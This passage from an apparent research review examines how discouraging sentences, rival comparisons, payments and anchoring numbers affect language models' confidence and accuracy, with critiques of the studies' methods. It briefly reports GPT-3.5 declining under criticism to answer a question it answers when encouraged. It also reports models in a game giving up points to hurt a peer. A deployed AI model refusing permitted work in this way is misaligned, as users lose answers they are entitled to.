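| "I've seen others do this…" | 53 / 50 | 46 / 22 | 73 / 33 |

Informativeness fell where truthfulness rose. ChatGPT's answers to the taunt about everyone else were truthful 6 points more often and informative 6 points less often. Flan-T5's truthfulness fell 20 points and its informativeness rose 23. This looks more like a change in how readily the models commit to an answer than in what they know, which makes it closer to willingness than to forced accuracy.

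The effect wasn't specific to comparison either. Telling ChatGPT that the task was beyond its abilities raised its truthfulness to 77%, almost as much as the taunt did. Wang and colleagues report that the ten sentences raised informativeness by 6% on average, but in their own results it fell from 31% to 21% for Vicuna and from 34% to 31% for ChatGPT.

They also tried pairs of sentences on ChatGPT. Adding the sentence about others' efficiency to the one about being out of its depth beat the average single sentence on five of seven tasks, but adding it to a sentence about regretting a late start did so on only one. These results give little evidence of a stable effect of comparison.

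### How the headline gains arose

NegativePrompt is mostly known for relative improvements of 12.89% on Instruction Induction and 46.25% on BIG-Bench. Both improvements depend on choosing the best of the ten sentences for each task after seeing the scores. The next table gives the results averaged over the five models. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert level.

| Tasks and instructions | No added sentence | Average of ten sentences | Best sentence for each task |
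|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 56.08 | 54.37 | 62.03 |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written | 52.56 | 52.98 | 59.70 |
| Instruction Induction, human-written, with five examples | 59.47 | 64.15 | 67.62 |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written, with five examples | 57.74 | 61.92 | 65.62 |
| BIG-Bench, human-written | 14.31 | 14.96 | 18.37 |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written | 7.72 | 10.28 | 12.67 |

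The last column gives average relative gains of 12.89% over the four Instruction Induction rows and 46.25% over the two BIG-Bench rows, which match the headline figures. With the average sentence, the gains are 3.2% and 18.9%. In the simplest case, with human-written instructions and no examples, the average sentence made performance worse, as four of the five models lost accuracy and GPT-4 gained 0.36 points.

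Relative gains are also misleading when the starting score is close to zero. Flan-T5's BIG-Bench score with machine-written instructions rose by about a third of a point, from 0.79 to 1.10, which is a relative gain of 39%. Across both BIG-Bench rows, the sentences added an average of 1.6 points.

Picking the best sentence after seeing the scores inflates the result, even if no sentence has any effect. Suppose all ten sentences are useless and each one's score on a task differs from the true score only by random noise. If the noise is independent and roughly normal, the highest of the ten scores will average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true score. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the "best" sentence would seem to add 7.7 points, which equals the gap between the average and the best sentence in the table's first row.

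Noise this large is plausible, since most of the Instruction Induction tasks have only 100 test items, and three have 25 or fewer. Some of the gap may be real, because a sentence could suit one task and not another, but a user who doesn't already have the answers can't tell which sentence to choose. The standard remedy is to choose the sentence using one set of questions and score it on another. A fair comparison would also test ten neutral rewordings of the original instruction and report the best score.

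Rewording alone can change a model's score greatly if the best phrasing is chosen after seeing the results. *The Wording Effect* (2026) gave eight models problems from three benchmarks, each phrased in many ways. On average, the share of problems a model solved under at least one phrasing was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved under every phrasing. In one case, the reported score was 93.4%, but the model solved 38.2% of problems under every phrasing and 99.2% under at least one. Choosing the best phrasing for each question is more extreme than choosing it for each task, but it introduces the same kind of bias.

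*The Wording Effect* also found that rewording a prompt mostly reduced strong models' accuracy but often improved that of weak ones. On hard mathematics problems, rewording helped Mistral-7B in 37.6% of cases and hurt it in 9.0%. A success cue tested only on a weak model might therefore appear to help merely because it changed the prompt.

The gains of 4 to 5 points with five examples are harder to dismiss, since they are averages over all ten sentences and all five models improved. But the baseline prompts had no added sentence. Without a neutral sentence in the same position for comparison, we can't tell whether the discouragement or just the extra text helped.

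### Praise, challenges and insults

NegativePrompt was a response to EmotionPrompt, a 2023 method that adds encouraging sentences to prompts. Wang and colleagues cite relative gains from EmotionPrompt of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench. If encouragement and discouragement both seem to help, the gains may not come from the emotional content.

In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this better by comparing different tones in one experiment. They wrote 18 sentences, six each of encouragement, provocation and criticism, and tried them on GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna with 23 tasks. The results below show accuracy on the nine harder tasks, averaged over the six sentences of each kind.

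| | No added sentence | Encouragement | Provocation | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA 2 | 23.6% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| Vicuna | 22.7% | 24.9% | 24.2% | 24.6% |

Every kind of sentence raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 3.4 points, and the kinds differed by at most 1.6 points for any one model. An extra sentence of almost any kind may have changed how these models handled the prompt, which is a simpler explanation than praise and insults both working by changing a model's belief in itself. The experiment included no neutral sentence, so it can't rule this out.

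Much of GPT-3.5's gain also came from one task, tracking seven objects as people swap them, where its accuracy rose from 20.4% to between 33.4% and 41.0%. Without that task, encouragement still raised accuracy by 2.2 points, but criticism raised it by 0.1 and provocation lowered it by about half a point.

None of the sentences reports how other models did, but two rank the model against other assistants. One calls it "the best assistant I have ever seen", and the other calls it the worst and adds "don't let me down again". For GPT-3.5, the praise was among the more effective sentences and the insult among the least effective. If comparison with better assistants improved the model's performance, the insult should have worked better than the praise. But the insult also refers to the model's own past failures, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of comparison.

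Nor did the effect of a given sentence carry over between models. "I don't believe you can do it" was among the best sentences for LLaMA 2 and was the worst one for Vicuna. (None of the 18 invokes a stereotype about a group, so they don't test stereotype threat. Encouragement might also matter more on unsolved problems, where a model must first decide whether to try.)

Chen and colleagues measured self-assessment separately, which makes their work more relevant here than NegativePrompt. GPT-3.5's self-efficacy scores stayed fairly steady under encouragement but varied a lot under provocation and criticism. Both the "worst assistant" sentence and "Show me the right answer" lowered them sharply, although the second doesn't question the model's ability. These scores have the same weaknesses as other self-efficacy ratings.

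Criticism may also make a model less willing to answer. After a prompt with a critical sentence about reflecting on its lack of progress, GPT-3.5 declined to choose between two orders of adjectives, though it answered the same question after an encouraging sentence. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate a pattern they call avoidance. If the pattern is common, some of the answers counted as wrong under criticism were refusals, and accuracy when the model must answer would have to be measured differently.

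### Telling a model that a peer is ahead

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) used a game and a set of questionnaires to compare models with other named models instead of with unnamed people. The game is the better evidence because it records what models chose rather than how they described their feelings.

Eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, chose among four ways of awarding points to themselves and a peer. In one version the options, with the model's points first, were 5 and 7, 4 and 2, 1 and −1, or −3 and −5. After the first choice, the researchers told each model that the peer was ahead or behind, by a small or a large margin, and let it switch. They then showed it an invented choice by the peer and let it switch again. Each version of the game produced 896 conversations.

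The models differed widely. With the payoffs above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 took the 4–2 option at every turn, whatever they heard about the peer. Llama 4 Maverick began with defensive choices and became more aggressive when it was behind. In another version of the experiment, it accepted a loss to impose a bigger one on the peer. So at least some models can choose differently when told that a peer is ahead.

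It is less certain that the news caused the change, because no group of models received a second turn without it. Pawitan and Holmes found, using questions of causal judgement, that asking a model to think again is enough to change many answers. In one much-quoted exchange from the game, a Qwen model gave up four points to hurt its opponent, but it did so after seeing the opponent make an aggressive move, which could be retaliation without any comparison.

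The measures are also hard to interpret. One is meant to show how strongly a model protects its lead. Claude and DeepSeek got the maximum of 1.0 on it with the payoffs above, although neither ever changed its choices in response to the score. Three of the four options give the same two-point lead, so a model that simply prefers the 4–2 split appears highly competitive. Another measure, labelled "self-first", goes up when the model gives up points of its own. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also interpret a steady preference for the 4–2 option as fairness in Mistral Small 3.2 but as hidden competitiveness in Claude and DeepSeek.

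The questionnaires adapt psychological scales for envy. In one, models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they related to statements about being outdone, such as one about finding it hard to bear that GPT-5 mini was more intelligent. Average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73, depending on the model and its rival. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "the audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating".

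Such answers are poor evidence of how a model would act. GPT-5 mini gave the highest envy ratings but played the game flexibly, weighing its own points against its standing. Llama 4 Maverick, the most destructive player, gave only moderate ratings. Hostile answers were also much rarer when the scenario was a workplace, which suggests that the models were fitting their answers to the setting. The statements prompt a model to answer as a jealous rival would, and a model trained on human writing can do that without any lasting competitive motive.

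Neither part measured confidence or accuracy on a task. A model that gives up points to stay ahead of a peer in a game might still solve just as many programming problems whether or not it is told that the peer solved them.

### Contests and rewards in recent models

The experiments with added sentences used models from 2023 or earlier. Two studies from 2026 tested related wording on much stronger models, but neither included information about how other models had performed in that wording.

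Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, had GPT-5.5 write each of five programming problems in nine styles, then solve each version nine times. One style presents the problem as a contest against other AI solvers, and one such prompt begins, "You are competing against other solvers on an exact two-way partition benchmark." Three of the problems came from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, and gave partial credit for better solutions. For the other two, the study measured how fast the resulting programs ran.

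| Olympiad problem | Contest style, mean score | Average of the other eight styles | Contest style, median | Highest median among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner Challenge | 79.4 | 65.5 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Message | 36.3 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Migrations | 26.9 | 24.6 | 20.0 | 28.1 |

The median shows that the contest style's 14-point advantage on Prisoner Challenge didn't come from one or two lucky runs. On Message, its median was no higher than that of several other styles, and on Migrations, its good mean came from two high scores. The contest style didn't help on the speed problems, and on one of them its typical run tied for the slowest.

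After correction for testing five problems, differences among the nine styles were significant on Prisoner Challenge (p = 0.048) but not on the other two Olympiad problems. The test was for whether the styles differ at all, not whether the contest style beats the rest. Each style also had only one prompt per problem, and the prompts differed in length and content.

Even if the advantage is real, rivalry may not explain it. The instructions for the contest style also asked for the strongest possible solution, which is useful advice on a problem with partial credit. The second-best style on Prisoner Challenge, at 75.0, used direct commands and didn't mention rivals. A better experiment would ask for a strong solution in every prompt and vary only the sentence about other solvers.

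*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of whether motivational language affects performance. It gave 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, copying distorted text and counting zeros in a table. Four prompts either promised $0.50 for each correct answer or said there was no payment, and two of the four also told the model that it was a human participant. A fifth prompt mentioned neither payment nor a human role.

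Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% under all five prompts. The promise of payment added 0.5 points with the ordinary prompt and nothing when the model was playing a human. Each model did each task 20 times, giving 3,680 answers per prompt. If the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error for a difference between two prompts is roughly 2 points, so a large average effect is unlikely.

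Belotti and colleagues also looked for effects that cancel out in the averages. Most differences for a single model and task were within 10 points, or two answers out of 20, and showed no consistent direction. Some were large. For example, with payment, GPT-5 mini scored 25 points higher at completing number sequences under the ordinary prompt and 40 points higher under the human one, but 25 and 20 points lower at copying strings of symbols. These results might be worth retesting, but with 184 pairs of model and task, we would expect a few differences this large by chance.

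Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computation. That seems too strong for models that can reason for longer on some questions than on others. Their experiment also left little room for extra effort, because it capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong. If the promise of money had led a model to check its work at length, its response could have exceeded the cap and been counted as wrong.

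Unlike a peer cue, a promised payment carries no information about whether the task is solvable. But the result makes it harder to assume that a motivational remark will change a recent model's accuracy just because it would change a person's. An experiment on peer cues should be able to detect small effects. At 60% accuracy, it would need about 9,400 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point change, though using the same tasks in every condition would usually reduce that number.

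## Anchoring on another model's score

A peer cue often includes a number, such as a rival's score of 30% on a benchmark. The number could affect a model's confidence even if it gives the model no useful information, because people's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen. Psychologists call such a number an *anchor*.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, recounted in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. One explanation is that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

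The usual measure of the effect is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) ≈ 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range for people at 0.4 to 0.6. Not every number people see affects their estimates, though. A commenter on *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* mentions a 2008 experiment in which the numbers were merely part of the surroundings, and a much larger replication found no effect.

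Suppose a model's median prospective confidence on a set of tasks is 70% under a neutral prompt, 64% when the prompt mentions a rival's score of 10%, and 72% when it mentions a rival's score of 90%. The anchoring index is (72 − 64)/(90 − 10) = 0.1. The low score changed confidence three times as much as the high one (6 points against 2), but it was also three times as far from 70%, so each score moved confidence a tenth of the way toward itself. A failure cue could therefore have a larger effect than a success cue even if the model is no more sensitive to failure than to success.

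### Telling anchoring from learning

A rival's score is evidence about how hard the tasks are, so Bayes' rule may justify some of that 8-point difference. If the model is told in the prompt that the 10 or the 90 came from a random-number generator, the number is not evidence of anything, so the index should be 0 and any effect on confidence is anchoring. If confidence changes only when the number is a rival's score, the model is probably treating the score as evidence, though it may still give it too much or too little weight.

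Anchoring and learning can also work in opposite directions. Suppose a model is 60% confident and expects a much stronger rival to score 95% on the same tasks. It then learns that the rival scored only 70%. The tasks are harder than it thought, so its confidence should fall, but an anchor of 70% would raise it.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) applied the random-number test to 50 factual questions. Each prompt included a number equal to the true answer either multiplied or divided by 1.5. The prompt described the number as coming from either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable reference source.

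With the random numbers, Qwen3-8B had an average index of 0.95, calculated on a logarithmic scale. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, and Qwen's answers were typically about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one. The index for gpt-oss-120b was only 0.04, so its answers were about 3% higher after the high anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices.

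Some of this resistance may come from models already knowing the answers, since a model that knows the answer can ignore any number, even one from a reliable source. Jhang downgraded the planned anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because preliminary screening showed that the two models knew too many of the answers.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) isolated the role of knowledge more cleanly by asking gpt-oss-120b to estimate both real facts and made-up quantities. Anchors had exactly zero effect on the facts and an almost total effect on the made-up quantities. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study made little difference. Bose points out that following the anchor may be rational for a made-up quantity, since the model has no other information.

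### How much unrelated numbers affect models

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on 100 questions, usually asking each question 100 times per condition. For 60 of the questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then asked for a figure. For the other 40, they put an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114."

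GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 36.7% of the comparison questions and 12.8% of the slot-machine questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 31.7% and 15.0%. The difference makes sense if models learn something from the comparisons, since people rarely ask whether a country has more than 2,500 fjords unless that number is plausible. But Huang and colleagues used different cut-offs for the two sets, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

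The slot-machine results also include effects other than anchoring. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if adding the sentence produced a statistically significant difference and changed the answers by more than 20% on average. They counted changes away from the anchor as well as toward it, and their comparison prompt had no extra sentence. A model that gets distracted by any irrelevant sentence would therefore seem prone to anchoring.

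Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a better control. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and placed a slot-machine sentence containing a number before each. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. Compared with the control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average answer moved toward the low anchor by 14% of the range of options and toward the high anchor by 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts were 6% and 2%, respectively. So irrelevant numbers affect at least some small models, and the extra text doesn't fully explain the effect.

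*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) studied six older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. It calculated the probability each model assigned to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, rather than collecting written answers. The prompts adapted the original United Nations question to other groups of countries and kept the anchors of 10 and 65. The higher anchor raised the models' expected answers by a median of 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. The 1974 human figure was 20 points, but it came from a single question.

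A model's anchoring index also depends on the task. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found an index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5 in a pricing scenario, while the other models' answers didn't change. GPT-4o's index was 34% on Huang and colleagues' comparison questions.

Newer models can anchor too. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, attached a good outcome to estimates on one side of a threshold. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave much higher estimates when the threshold was at the 80th percentile than when it was at the 20th. But the threshold was part of the question, so the model could reasonably have treated it as a hint about plausible answers.

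### What happens inside the model

Huang and colleagues looked for the anchor's influence inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They disrupted the model's processing of ten questions, then restored its internal activity one location at a time to see which ones brought back the original answer. Activity at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, so they concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect.

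That may be a feature of Llama models. Owusu and colleagues also found that the anchor's influence was concentrated in the earlier layers of their Llama models but in the middle and later layers of their Qwen models. They measured how much an anchor narrowed the gap between a model's scores for the correct option and for the anchor's option. They then kept selected connections between the model's components as they were under the control prompt and set everything else to its state under the anchored prompt. If this restored the gap, those connections probably carry the anchor's effect.

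The best method tested for selecting connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means that small sets of connections restore the whole gap. Selecting whole components instead scored at most 0.71. The effect therefore seems to depend on how information passes between components, rather than on a few components that are themselves biased.

Low and high anchors relied on much the same connections, which suggests that a single mechanism pulls the answer toward whichever number is present. If a rival's score works the same way, we may not need to explain the effect of a low score by discouragement and that of a high score by encouragement. But the anchors in this experiment were slot-machine results, and numbers about competence could also affect a model in other ways.

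Valencia-Clavijo used a simpler method, removing parts of the prompt in every combination and measuring how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. The results didn't always match the models' behaviour. GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher estimates after higher anchors, but the anchor's average contribution usually fell. Both can be true because the average gives all 101 possible answers equal weight, so it measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, not whether it favours high ones.

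A model's confidence in its answer may affect its resistance to anchors more than whether the answer is right. Owusu and colleagues cite a related 2026 study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. An irrelevant number may well mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly but with low confidence.

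### Judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use language models as judges, which score other models' work and decide whether to accept it. A rejected draft's score may still be in the prompt when a judge assesses the next draft. This is the closest tested case to a prompt that quotes a rival's result. The main difference is that the judge assesses someone else's work instead of forecasting its own success.

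Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. The first prompt gave only the task, the text and the marking criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave the attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had picked at random between 0 and 3.99. The next table compares the third prompt with the first.

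| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's average drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.14 points, because the size of the drop varied between texts and there were only 20 texts. The average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers but only 0.05 for code reviews. A ceiling effect can't fully explain the drops, because when the judge's usual score for a text was between 3 and 4.5, the average drop was still 0.23 points.

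These results show that the judgments weren't independent of the earlier scores, but they don't show that the judges were irrational. Unlike in a test with an openly random number, the prompt didn't disclose that the scores were random, and a low score for an earlier draft is some evidence that the revised text has problems too. The prompt with the score also included an attempt number, which may have had its own effect.

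Two closer tests of GPT-4.1 suggest that the score has more than one kind of effect. On a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference, whereas ordinary anchoring would have produced lower marks after 1.0. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so GPT-4.1 may have reacted to learning that the text had failed before, as it might to a failure cue without a number.

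On a summary, the earlier score did affect GPT-4.1's new score, which rose by 0.27 points for each extra point on the earlier one. This is comparable to an anchoring index of 0.27. GPT-4.1's usual score for this text was 4.25, and the earlier scores averaged 2.48. If it had moved 27% of the way toward each earlier score, its average would have dropped by 0.47 points. The actual drop was 0.43, so simple anchoring could account for nearly all of it.

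Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which a Llama-3-8B classifier had sorted into three categories. Compared with human labels, the classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of these correctly without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers added a wrong label to the prompt, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

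This was a harsh test, because every label it supplied was wrong. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on about 49% of all 441 messages, and the original classifier was right on 50%. If the prompts had included the classifier's real labels throughout, giving them some weight might have been sensible. (An earlier label also reveals an answer, unlike a score, so copying could explain part of the effect.)

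### From numerical answers to forecasts of success

None of these experiments asked a model to estimate its chance of success after showing it another model's score. The closest work on confidence, Harshavardhan's *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested whether confidence changes when models build on their own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 answered 150 questions, and the pattern differed between models. Confidence changed most on open-ended questions and hardly at all on factual ones.

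Forecasts may well be easy to anchor. A model can't recall its chance of solving a new task the way it recalls a fact, so its forecast may behave more like one of Bose's made-up quantities. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, coding models' forecasts barely separated the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, which suggests that the models had little information of their own to weigh against an anchor. But models can also adjust their forecasts too little. Suvarna and colleagues found that models lowered their forecasts on harder tasks by less than their success rates fell. We therefore can't use an index from factual questions to predict how far a rival's score will move a forecast.

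The indices give a rough estimate of the effect size an experiment should be able to detect. Suppose a model is shown a rival's score of either 10% or 90%. If the anchoring index were 0.13, as it was for the small models' answers about the United Nations, median confidence would differ by about 10 points between the two conditions. With the human index of 0.36, it would differ by about 29 points.

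Anchoring should also raise individual forecasts that start below the rival's score and lower those that start above it. Suppose every prompt mentions a rival's score of 30% and each forecast moves a tenth of the way toward it. A forecast of 90% falls to 84%, one of 50% falls to 48%, and one of 10% rises to 12%. Learning that the tasks are hard should instead lower all three. Checking whether forecasts below 30% rise or fall would therefore distinguish the two effects, while AUROC wouldn't.

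A direct experiment would show a model the number 10 or 90 and then ask for its prospective confidence. It would tell some copies of the model that the number is a rival's percentage score and others that it is random. It would also need a neutral control and a failure cue without a number, since GPT-4.1's scores for the creative text suggest that news of a failure can matter whatever the score. If the tasks have numerical answers, the number might affect those answers directly, so forced accuracy could fall even if the cue had no effect on the model's view of its own competence.

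### What reduces anchoring

Evidence that more reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the two reasoning models showed anchoring on the fewest questions, 22% and 25%. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found less anchoring among reasoning models in simulated price negotiations. But reasoning models differ from other models in many ways besides how long they think. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that larger reasoning budgets didn't reduce anchoring. When Kapetanovic and colleagues required GPT-4.1 to analyse the summary step by step, the drop caused by the earlier score grew from 0.43 points to 0.63.

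When the prompt warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and revision history, its new score for the same summary no longer depended on whether the earlier one was high or low. The new score was still 0.46 points lower than when the prompt contained no history, so the warning seems to have removed the effect of the earlier number but not the effect of the failure. The warning worked better on the compliance messages, where GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label. A warning that works for one task may therefore fail for another, even with the same model.

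Huang and colleagues tried several other remedies on two small models. The table gives the percentage of questions that still showed clear anchoring.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| A chance to revise the answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Further training on unanchored conversations | 33.3 | 37.0 |
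| Setting its own standard before answering | 24.7 | 40.8 |

The last remedy asks the model to decide how it will judge the question before it answers. It halved the share of Llama's comparison questions that showed anchoring, from 38.3% to 19.0%, but the share for slot-machine questions rose from 29.0% to 33.3%. For Qwen, the slot-machine share rose from 35% to 50%. So none of the remedies that only changed the prompt lowered the overall share for both models.

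Asking for several estimates isn't reliable either. Jhang had models give five weighted estimates and averaged them. Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* got more consistent results by asking models to restate the anchor before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five questions tested, but the reduction was small, and DeepSeek-V3's anchoring increased. With only five questions, a reduction on every one still gives p = 0.06 on a two-sided sign test.

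Another approach is to give the judge a better anchor. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing the judge a scored example of the same kind of work so that it uses the scale more consistently. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends including a reference answer that deserves full marks. Both give the judge something relevant to compare the work with, unlike a random earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues think the most direct safeguard against an irrelevant earlier score is to leave it out.

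## Stereotype threat and its possible analogue in language models

A failure cue can be about a whole group, as when a prompt mentions that AI models are poor at spatial puzzles. Some psychologists think that reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group can lower their performance by making them worry about confirming it, an effect known as *stereotype threat*. If language models had an equivalent, a failure cue could make them less accurate even on tasks they can do.

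### The effect in people

Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the idea in 1995. They gave Black and white students at Stanford University a hard verbal test. Some students heard that it measured intellectual ability, and others heard that it was a laboratory exercise in problem solving. After Steele and Aronson adjusted for scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, Black students did worse than white students when they thought the test measured ability, and about as well when they didn't. In a later experiment, simply asking students to record their race beforehand lowered Black students' scores. (Because of the SAT adjustment, the results don't mean that the gap in raw scores would disappear without stereotype threat.)

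A 1999 experiment by Spencer, Steele and Quinn comes closer to a peer cue. *Stereotype Threat*, by Ehrhardt, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Ninković, describes how men and women of above-average mathematical ability took a mathematics test after being told either that the sexes scored equally on it or that it showed gender differences. Women scored about as well as men in the first group and significantly worse in the second. A woman who knows the stereotype would take the second message to mean that other women did badly on the test.

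*Age-Based Stereotype Threat Mechanisms* (Barber, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of the effect. One is that worry takes up working memory, the limited amount of information a person can keep in mind and work with. People under threat are more aroused, try to suppress unpleasant feelings and keep checking how they are doing, which leaves less working memory for the task. The other is that threat makes people cautious, so they concentrate on avoiding mistakes, answer more slowly and hold back answers they are unsure of.

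To test these explanations, Barber and colleagues had 93 adults aged 60 to 82 do a working-memory task twice. Before the second round, 45 of them read instructions meant to evoke the stereotype of mental decline in old age, and the other 48 read ordinary instructions. The threatened group's rate of correct detections improved less with practice than the control group's, and they left more items unanswered. The two groups didn't differ in speed or rate of false alarms, so neither explanation fits completely.

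Participants had 1.5 seconds to respond, so an unanswered item could mean that they ran out of time or that they chose not to guess. Some of what looks like a loss of ability in people may therefore be a loss of willingness to answer, which matters when comparing them with language models.

### How the effect has fared in replications

Larger and stricter tests have found small effects or none. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) tested 2,064 Dutch secondary-school students in a registered report, which means reviewers approved the study plan before data collection began. They found no effect of stereotype threat on girls' mathematics scores.

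Ehrhardt and colleagues suggest that Dutch girls may not hold the stereotype or may not worry about confirming it, and they don't think this result is enough to overturn the earlier literature. That seems to give the earlier work too much credit. They also note that published studies found the effect more often than unpublished ones, although the unpublished studies were methodologically sound. The average effect in published studies is therefore probably too high.

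A 2019 meta-analysis by Shewach, Sackett and Quint found an average stereotype threat effect of −0.14 standard deviations across 45 samples and 3,532 people, counting only conditions that could occur in a real high-stakes test. This would move a typical test-taker from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. They also found signs of publication bias. Barber and colleagues cite a larger average effect of 0.37 for older adults' working memory, which would move a typical person to about the 35th percentile.

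The human evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a large effect in language models. If mentioning other models' failures cut a model's accuracy by 20 points, stereotype threat would be a poor explanation even by analogy, because its effect in people is rarely that large.

### What an analogue would need

To show something like stereotype threat, a model would have to count itself in the group that the cue describes. The cue would also have to carry no information about the question, since otherwise a loss of confidence could be good reasoning. And the model's accuracy when forced to answer would have to fall along with its confidence, because the claim about humans is that their performance falls. The prompts about rivals in NegativePrompt and neuralFOMO don't meet the first condition, since they compare the model with others instead of describing a group it belongs to.

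Cues are hard to make uninformative. The statement "AI models are poor at spatial puzzles" gives a model information about both the puzzles and itself. Steele and Aronson avoided part of this problem by giving everyone the same questions and changing only the stated purpose of the test. A researcher could likewise describe the same questions to a model either as a test of a known weakness of AI models or as a check of whether the wording is clear. But questions that expose a weakness are probably harder than average, so the stated purpose would still hint at their difficulty. Adding the same true statement to both prompts, such as "Models like you solve 60% of these questions," would help.

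Another approach is to compare cues about weaknesses in the model's own family with cues about the same weaknesses in an equally able rival family. Models' errors overlap almost as much across families as within them, so cues about its own family should lower the model's confidence only slightly more. If they lower it much more, that would suggest that group membership itself matters.

The accuracy requirement is the hardest to meet, because a model can have good reason to respond to a cue by lowering its confidence or skipping a question, but rarely by giving a worse answer.

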